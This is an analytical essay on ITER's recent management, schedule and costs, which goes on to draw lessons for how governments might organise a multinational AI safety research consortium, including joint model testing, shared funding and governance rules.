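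The better relationship with the regulator has had at least one concrete result. In June 2026 the Council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from the French rules that implement the European pressure equipment directive. ITER expects this to save time and money without lowering quality.

As in 2015, new managers arrived at Fusion for Energy and the ITER Organization at roughly the same time. Fusion for Energy's senior management had been in transition since the end of 2022. The agency reorganised in 2023 and finished filling its vacant senior and middle management posts in March 2025.

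### Why the 2024 baseline starts later

The 2024 plan drops the brief early test, combines several assembly stages and begins operation with a machine that can do useful research. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports that the plan also includes more testing before assembly, to reduce the risk of finding faults afterwards. The project has built a facility to test magnets at their working temperature before installation, because a faulty magnet is far easier to repair in a hall than inside a finished reactor.

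The engineers are taking the same caution with the first wall, which faces the plasma. Its final panels will be water-cooled, and a panel damaged by unstable plasma could leak into the vessel. For the first research phase, the engineers will therefore install temporary panels that absorb the heat of each pulse without water cooling. Researchers will learn to control the plasma with these panels in place before the permanent wall goes in.

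The new plan also replaces the wall's beryllium with tungsten, which melts at a much higher temperature. It raises the power of one of the main heating systems from 20 to 40 megawatts for the first phase and to 60 for a later one. The extra heating requires 48 microwave tubes in addition to the original 24.

The treaty did not prevent these large design changes, which affect several members. More than half of the steel blocks behind the wall were already finished, so the engineers are adjusting the thickness of the new panels to fit them. Fusion for Energy offered to supply up to 16 of the extra tubes if it could pay less cash in return. Barabaschi's paper describes agreements with Japan and Russia for the additional tubes, so Europe's offer may not have been accepted. Even so, the members were bargaining over who would do new work and how they would be compensated, which critics had said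 the treaty made very difficult. But these changes were part of a general revision that every member knew was unavoidable. An isolated change that hurt one member would be harder to agree on.

### A working plan without formal approval

In its 2025 audit, the European Court of Auditors notes that the Council endorsed the new baseline as a working plan for monitoring progress, "without prejudice to overall costs", but did not formally approve it. Barabaschi wrote that the Council had "signalled its overall approval" of the schedule and had approved the costs up to the end of 2028, subject to agreement from the capitals. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the auditors cite the Council's meeting of June 2024 and the Council went further that November.

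In its latest statement, from June 2026, the Council praised the project's execution under Baseline 2024 but did not announce formal approval of the baseline. This arrangement lets work continue without the unanimous vote that the treaty requires for a new total budget, and it postpones the argument about money.

That argument could be serious, at least in Europe. The auditors put Europe's bill at €25.8 billion, about 19% above the estimate of a year earlier, and call the new baseline the main cause. But they had also criticised the previous estimate as much too low because it still used the milestones and costs of 2016. Some of the increase is therefore an old overrun that was recorded late.

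The auditors thought that Fusion for Energy had not properly recorded four risks:

- Euratom and France may be unable to keep paying the higher contributions.
- The members may refuse to extend the treaty, which expires in 2042, although the project is now due to end in 2059. A French decree also requires the reactor to be operating by April 2037 unless France grants more time.
- Fusion projects elsewhere may make ITER less relevant before it produces results.
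- Changes to what Europe has to deliver may reduce the innovation that comes from the work.

According to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, Fusion for Energy acknowledged these risks and said it was working to include them in its register. It added that tungsten and simpler facilities for handling radioactive parts would lower some costs.

The treaty's expiry could give each member its clearest veto, because the members would have to agree to continue. Under the current schedule, deuterium-tritium operation begins in 2039, only three years before the treaty expires.

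### Seven modules in less than twenty months

The first repaired module went into the pit on 10 April 2025, three weeks early, according to WordlessTech, a technology blog. The team had taken six months and ten days to assemble it. The first attempt at a module, in 2021 and 2022, took 18 months, according to the ITER Organization's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track*.

The sixth module was installed on 28 July 2026, almost six months early. The ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the new expected date for the ninth, which had been December 2027.

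The seventh, in November, was the first that the crew had to lower between two others. They brought it down 14 centimetres further out than its final position, where the gap was wider, and paused regularly to let the load stop swaying. Voltgrid News reports that the descent took four hours. The assembly programme manager now expects to finish the lifts by early spring 2027.

From the first lift to the seventh, the crew installed a module every three and a quarter months on average, compared with about four months in the original plan.

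### Better leaders, or an easier job?

The project's good scores for cost and schedule may reflect an easier plan, because they are measured against its own new baseline. If planners add 10% to every estimate, the cost index will reach 1.1, the level Barabaschi reported, even if nobody works more efficiently. A longer schedule would likewise make it easier to finish on time.

A generous plan cannot explain all of the improvement, though. According to Barabaschi, the project did 30% more work in 2024 than in any previous year. Assembly time also fell from 18 months to just over six. Neither comparison depends on the new schedule. But the 18 months included a pandemic and the teams' first attempt at the job, so some improvement would have come under any manager. Nicolas Sapet, who leads the module assembly, says in the ITER Organization's *Sector module lift* that the plan assumed the teams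 would learn, and that they have learned faster than expected.

Another explanation is that most of the parts had arrived, so the members could no longer delay the project much. This is true of the magnets, whose production finished in 2025 after about 17 years, but less true of the vessel, because Europe delivered three of its five sectors in 2026, in March, May and October. The sector that arrived in March was in the pit by late November, and assembling a module takes around six months, which left little time to spare. It was November before Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) could report that all the large parts for the core were on site. For most of this period the assembly teams still depended on European factories, which delivered in time.

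The ITER Organization hires and pays the assembly contractors itself, so the project may instead be doing well because its most urgent work is now under the Director-General's control. If so, the recent success supports what critics of the treaty have long said.

But central control was evidently not enough, because the centre also controlled assembly in 2021 and 2022, when it took 18 months over one module and then installed it with known defects. Between the two attempts, the parts were repaired, the staff gained experience and rechecked the assembly documents, and the leaders changed. The most important management decision was probably to repair the parts before assembling them.

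Barabaschi and his managers therefore seem to deserve a good part of the credit for the improvement in assembly. But this is limited evidence that the treaty was not to blame for the earlier failures, because the treaty matters least during assembly. Bigot's term also shows that a good start can be misleading. He too arrived with a new plan and met his early milestones, but parts that were already late in 2018 did not change the official date until years later.

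### Results that would separate the explanations

The next large job is to weld the nine sectors together. The ITER Organization and its contractors will do this themselves, so success would be evidence of good management and engineering but little evidence of whether the treaty works.

The parts that members still have to deliver will be a better test of the treaty. The divertor is the most demanding of these. A Chinese consortium will assemble the Japanese, Russian and European components before they go to France. Barabaschi expected the first Japanese and Russian components in 2026 and the first European inner targets in 2027. All 54 cassettes must be in place before research starts in 2034. India is also due to supply power equipment for the heating system in 2028. Comparing these deliveries with the work at the site would give four possible outcomes.

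| Work run by the centre | Parts still due from members | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | Better management, with a treaty that is workable |
| On time | Late | The treaty, or the members' budgets |
| Late | On time | Poor central management, or a very difficult machine |
| Late | Late | The machine itself, or a recovery that was mostly a new plan |

The reason for a delay would matter as much as the delay itself. A divertor component could be late because tungsten tiles crack in testing, which might happen in any organisation. But if it is late because two members disagree about who should pay for an adjustment, and the board cannot settle the dispute even with the reserve fund, the case for blaming the treaty would be considerably stronger.

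The first delay in the 2024 plan, however small, would also be informative. Bigot and Barabaschi each began by rejecting an inherited schedule, which is easier for a new leader than announcing a delay in his own. If Barabaschi announces the delay as soon as his staff calculate it, the concealment under Motojima and Bigot will look like a failing of their administrations. If he instead becomes the third Director-General in a row to keep a date in public that his staff have given up in private, the more likely cause is that the job requires taking every honest forecast to seven governments with a request for money.

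## What ITER implies for a multinational AI safety research consortium

Governments that want to study AI safety together have not yet signed anything like the ITER Agreement, so they can still choose how to pay for the work and who will run it. AI safety research covers how to find out what an AI system can do, stop people misusing it, and make it act as its developers intend (alignment). Government institutes from different countries already test AI systems together, and an international fund led by the United Kingdom pays for alignment research. There are also proposals for something much larger, a few of which cite ITER as a model.

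### Ten institutes that divide the work of testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a government institute or office that evaluates AI systems, which for the United Kingdom is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's latest meeting, in Seoul in July.

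The members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A first proposal to rename it failed in 2025 because some members objected, according to Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the members settled on the present name that December and made the United Kingdom coordinator. The Network therefore seems to work largely by consensus, though any group might want everyone's agreement before changing its name.

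A coordinator has much less power than even ITER's Director-General. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised joint work "in line with our mandates", so each institute still answers to its own government. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST, and NIST (2026) wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. ITER's Council delegates likewise represent their own governments while overseeing a joint project.

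The Network's joint tests are the closest thing in AI safety to contributions in kind. In the third and largest, nine of the ten members tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they divided the work. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information and ran most of them. Other institutes translated the tasks into eight languages and judged the results, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. The United Kingdom led the tests on cyberattacks, which it ran with Australia and the EU. The United States did not take part, but the others reused code its institute had written. The cyberattack tests used models that anyone can download, so no company had to grant access.

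Each language needed 156 tasks and 132 tools, and a translator might change a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed to complete it. Seah and colleagues report that such mismatches sometimes made tools fail. ITER's members had a similar problem when they disagreed about where a pipe should end.

Mismatched test software can be harder to notice than mismatched steel parts, because the test may still produce a believable number. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on the same school mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore at first found that the model answered 89.9% correctly, while the Americans found 96.4%. After sharing their code and records, the institutes discovered that they had extracted the answers differently and set different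 limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. The exercise took about two months, whereas ITER needed about three years to recover from its misfitting vessel sectors and corroded pipes.

### The Alignment Project's cash and computing

The Alignment Project is closer to a common budget. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several philanthropic funds. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. UK AISI's researchers advise the projects.

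Applicants competed for the money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the second stage. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. But the funders kept some control, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

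The first 60 grants went to projects in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. ITER's members divided the work of building the machine in advance partly to avoid this result. Canada protected its researchers more simply, by offering up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025) in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. A government can evidently require that its money be spent at home without promising to make a particular part.

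The fund can also stop paying a late supplier, which the ITER Organization cannot do for parts that members provide. The fund normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work, and only if they report on their milestones.

However, a common fund does not guarantee steady money. In February 2026 the British government and UK AISI announced a second round for that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

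### Proposals on the scale of ITER

People use "CERN for AI" to describe several quite different plans, most of which involve a large public laboratory with its own computers. The most detailed European version, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, more than Evroux's estimate for building all of ITER. The EU and member countries would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that EU law already provides for research partnerships. Tiers of membership would let more countries join later while protecting sensitive technology.

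The think tank Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to the newest systems, letting researchers compare them in ways no single company could. It also thinks that CERN's founding convention, with its direct government contributions, insulates the laboratory from political pressure. But these protections may not be enough, since ITER also has a treaty and direct contributions, and American senators still repeatedly threatened its funding.

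Several proposals refer to ITER itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN. The project would recruit leading experts, have large amounts of computing power, and get access to models through agreements with their developers. Governments would not have to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups ITER with CERN and the International Space Station as projects whose fixed costs exceed the budgets of universities and even some countries, and lists a "CERN for AI Safety" as one possibility. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites ITER in its references. A campaigner's fact sheet, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, also lists ITER as a model for a joint venture costing at least $15 billion, but that proposal is much less developed than the European plan.

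Other plans are less international or more tentative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership between governments and companies that the United States would lead with its allies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for one version of a CERN for AI but is not sure it is the right overall plan.

| Body or plan | Who gives cash | Who gives computing, staff or model access | Who decides |
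|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Each institute seems to cover its own costs | Institutes give staff, translations, code and test runs | The members, apparently by consensus |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropic funds | AWS gives computing; UK AISI gives expert advice | Expert reviewers and a board, with separate scoring by funders if they wish |
| European CERN for AI | Mainly the EU and member countries | The laboratory would pay for computing from its budget | A Joint Undertaking under EU law |
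| AI Safety Project | Governments or other backers | The project would have its own computing and recruit its own experts; developers would give model access by agreement | Still open, and not necessarily governments |

ITER is a fair precedent for rival governments starting a project that most of them could not afford alone, but a poor one for finishing it on time. The seven lessons below are inferences from its history, and nobody has tested them on an AI consortium of comparable size because none exists.

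### Where software changes the problem

Four differences between a reactor and AI research affect whether contributions in kind would work.

Contributions in kind are safer when they are software, because software is easy to copy. If one institute writes a good test, the other nine can use it the same day, and two institutes can write competing versions without doubling the cost of the whole project. A member that leaves cannot easily take back code it has already shared, whereas ITER still needs the parts that Russia has not yet delivered. Computing and staff time are harder to share, because two projects cannot use the same hour on the same chip, and an institute that promises a hundred hours of a Farsi speaker's time must also recruit one.

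Research goals change as results arrive, which makes long-term contributions riskier. ITER's members divided up a machine whose purpose has stayed the same since 2006. An AI consortium that divided up its research in the same way might assign one country a five-year programme on a type of model that developers abandon after two years. The country would still want credit for what it had promised, and its researchers would still want their jobs. According to UK AISI, France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and to begin with lightweight tests. That advice would be hard to follow if each country's contribution were fixed in advance.

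Useful work can take months instead of decades, so members are stuck with a bad division of labour for less time. The Network improved its methods from one joint test to the next. For example, it used two AI models instead of one to judge the results, and at first it hid their verdicts from the human judges to avoid influencing them. The Alignment Project's grants are short too. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that UK AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the rest. But a three-month delay matters more in a six-month project, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the last part arrives.

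Secrecy and rivalry add to the problems of contributions in kind. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. It has good reason, since criminals could misuse the data and developers could train their models on the answers. But the other members have to take on trust any part they cannot inspect, whereas ITER's inspectors could at least measure the steel. Easy copying also becomes a danger, because a government that gives a secret to a partner cannot get it back if the partner becomes a rival.

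ITER shows how national channels can slow sharing even without such secrets. Companies that want its knowledge mostly have to go through the domestic agencies. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* quotes Alain Bécoulet as saying that "a company should be nominated by a member". A small AI laboratory might reasonably do without last month's test results if it needed a ministry's nomination to see them.

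Contributions in kind therefore seem safest for finished things that others can check and copy, such as translations, test code and human judgements of a model's answers. They are least suitable for research that may change direction and for anything one member must keep secret. Computing falls in between. Cloud credits are nearly as flexible as cash, but time on a national supercomputer may come with its own rules and technical quirks, and Singapore AISI lists hardware among the small differences that can change a test's results.

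### Who should be able to decide

ITER's Director-General was responsible for the whole machine but could not instruct the agencies that bought its parts. An AI consortium could match authority to responsibility by giving whoever must publish the joint result the power to set the specification, reject a contribution and pay someone else to fix it. Singapore had some of this control in the third joint test because it ran most of the fraud and privacy tests itself.

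The analogy may fail because research is less predictable than construction. A powerful director can usefully stop a factory from welding in the wrong order, but in research might just as easily stop an unpopular idea that would have worked. Strong central authority may also be less necessary in research. The suppliers of CERN's big detectors delivered without it, largely because they wanted the data, and AI researchers who will publish from a joint test have a similar motive.

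The ITER Council treated every decision as needing unanimity, even where the treaty allowed a vote. The founders of an AI consortium could list the few matters that need everyone's consent, perhaps new money, new members and the release of dangerous material, and let a majority decide the rest, including changes to a test. They would also need a chair willing to call votes.

Majority voting would probably help most with work that the centre can carry out itself. If five institutes vote to replace a sixth institute's test, the sixth can withdraw its staff. Leaving would be much easier than leaving ITER, because the institute would have no half-built magnet to deliver. Governments will also refuse to be outvoted on their secrets.

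An AI consortium should appoint people on merit, whereas appointments at ITER depended partly on nationality. It could advertise its top posts to everyone and reserve none for a particular country. The Centre for Future Generations likewise wants leaders who can attract talented people quickly, and in its full report it looks for ideas in ARPA-type institutions, which are research agencies modelled on an American defence agency that gives its programme managers unusual freedom.

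However, merit is harder to judge in a field this young. Many people with the right experience have worked for the companies whose systems the consortium would test, and UK AISI has hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments may also require security clearances that exclude foreigners. Even good appointments might not be enough, since Bernard Bigot arrived at ITER with wide experience and authority and still kept the project's public target date when his staff no longer believed it.

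### Six institutes and one shared evaluation

Until 2015, ITER's head had very little discretionary money. A hypothetical example shows why a central reserve could help an AI consortium. Six institutes each owe one part of a shared evaluation, such as the tasks, the tools or the scoring software, and each has an independent 80% chance of delivering on time. The chance that all six parts arrive on time is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

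Now suppose a central team has enough money and skilled staff to replace any one late part. The evaluation then also succeeds if exactly one institute is late, which has a probability of 6 × 0.2 × 0.8^5, or 39.3%. The chance of success therefore rises from 26.2%, when all six had to be on time, to 65.5%. Without the central team, each institute would need a 93% chance of being on time to match this.

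The members could get the same 66% without spending anything on a reserve if they designed the evaluation to work with any five of its six parts. This is often possible in software. A test planned for nine languages is still useful if only eight are finished, whereas ITER's vacuum vessel needs all nine of its sectors.

The example overstates the benefit of the reserve in two ways. Institutes are often late for the same reason, such as waiting for a company to give them access to its model, and a reserve cannot replace that access. The institutes might also try less hard if they know they will be rescued. If each is on time only 70% of the time as a result, the chance of success with the reserve is 42%, which is still better than 26% but a poor return on the money. The consortium could discourage this by making a late institute repay part of the cost.

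A reserve of staff and computing could also be more useful than a reserve of cash. A late ITER part usually needs a factory, which a manager can hire, but a late test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon needs a handful of specialists, who may already work for the institute that is behind schedule.

### Paying for changes that help others

Until ITER had a reserve fund, a member had good reason to refuse a change that cost it money and helped the others. AI institutes could face the same problem with staff time. Suppose one institute has finished a test, and rewriting it in a common format would take three weeks but save each of the other five institutes one week. The group would have a net gain of two weeks, but the institute doing the work would lose three. The centre could compensate that institute by lending it a programmer or giving it extra computing.

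For many small changes, though, negotiating the payment would take longer than making the change. Institutes that meet every week can also trade favours informally, as the Network's members seem to do. A government institute with a fixed number of posts may be unable to use extra money to hire more staff. Formal compensation is probably worth the trouble only when a change would disrupt an institute's plans for months.

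### One team for the interfaces

ITER's members fought over the large components, and nobody took responsibility for some of the connections between them. An AI consortium should put one team in charge of the formats, settings and scoring rules, and let that team test each part before the joint test begins.

The Network's own results support this more directly than anything at ITER. In the cyberattack tests, Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Capable models could sometimes work around these faults, so they may not have caused every failure. But one task named the wrong file, and that mistake ruined four out of ten attempts. A team that had tried the task first would probably have noticed the error.

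Too much uniformity would also be a mistake. The institutes found their error in the 2024 pilot because they ran the same test separately and got different answers. If all three had used the same faulty code, they would have agreed on a wrong number. An interface team should therefore set common rules but leave at least one institute free to repeat the test with its own software. ITER can't check its work this way because it won't build a second vacuum vessel to compare with the first.

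### Reviews that people outside can read

ITER's Council restricted access to the 2013 management assessment and had neglected many earlier recommendations. An AI consortium could publish its reviews by default and require its governing body to respond to each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any it rejects. Publication matters partly because the members would be judging themselves, and outsiders are more likely to ask whether earlier advice was followed.

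The Network is already in the habit of being frank about its results. Singapore AISI, for example, published its uncorrected result from the pilot alongside the corrected one. But it is easier to be frank about a mathematics test than about a machine costing billions, and a review that described how to get past a model's safeguards could not be fully public. The consortium could publish a version without the dangerous details and have an outside body confirm that nothing else was removed.

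Publicity may also have less effect than people hope, since ITER's Council accepted the 2013 findings before the press reported them. A rule requiring the governing body to respond is probably more valuable than publication alone.

### The case for separate small teams

Many researchers could do useful safety work without a consortium. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, welcomed the Alignment Project by arguing that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test of data leaks that South Korea and Singapore ran as a pair.

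Independent projects also tolerate delays better. If six institutes each run their own study and each has a 0.8 probability of finishing on time, about five finish on time on average, and the chance that none does is less than one in ten thousand. A joint evaluation that needs a part from each of the same institutes has only a 26% chance of finishing on time. When nobody knows which line of research will work, it makes sense to run many independent projects.

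*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects on different grounds. It argues that the main obstacles to AI safety are enforcement and political will, and that governments should first agree on a treaty with red lines and then set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If so, even a well-run research consortium could do harm by occupying the diplomats who might otherwise have negotiated the treaty. The argument depends on the two efforts competing for the same people, and it is weaker if inspectors would need test methods that researchers haven't yet developed.

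Few small teams could afford the computing to study the largest models, and a company may be unwilling to open an unreleased system to dozens of separate groups. Teams that never compare methods can also publish figures that look comparable but are not, as the institutes nearly did in 2024. NAAIMES (2026) tries to solve this problem with a guide to good practice for independent evaluators, which costs far less than a joint laboratory.

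ITER's founders had a stronger reason to pool their efforts than AI safety researchers do, because a tokamak is useless until it is complete. Most AI safety research can be useful in small pieces, so anyone proposing a consortium should have to show which work needs one. Shared computing and negotiated access to unreleased models are the best candidates. Governments could provide both from a common budget and let separate teams compete to use them, without dividing the research among countries.
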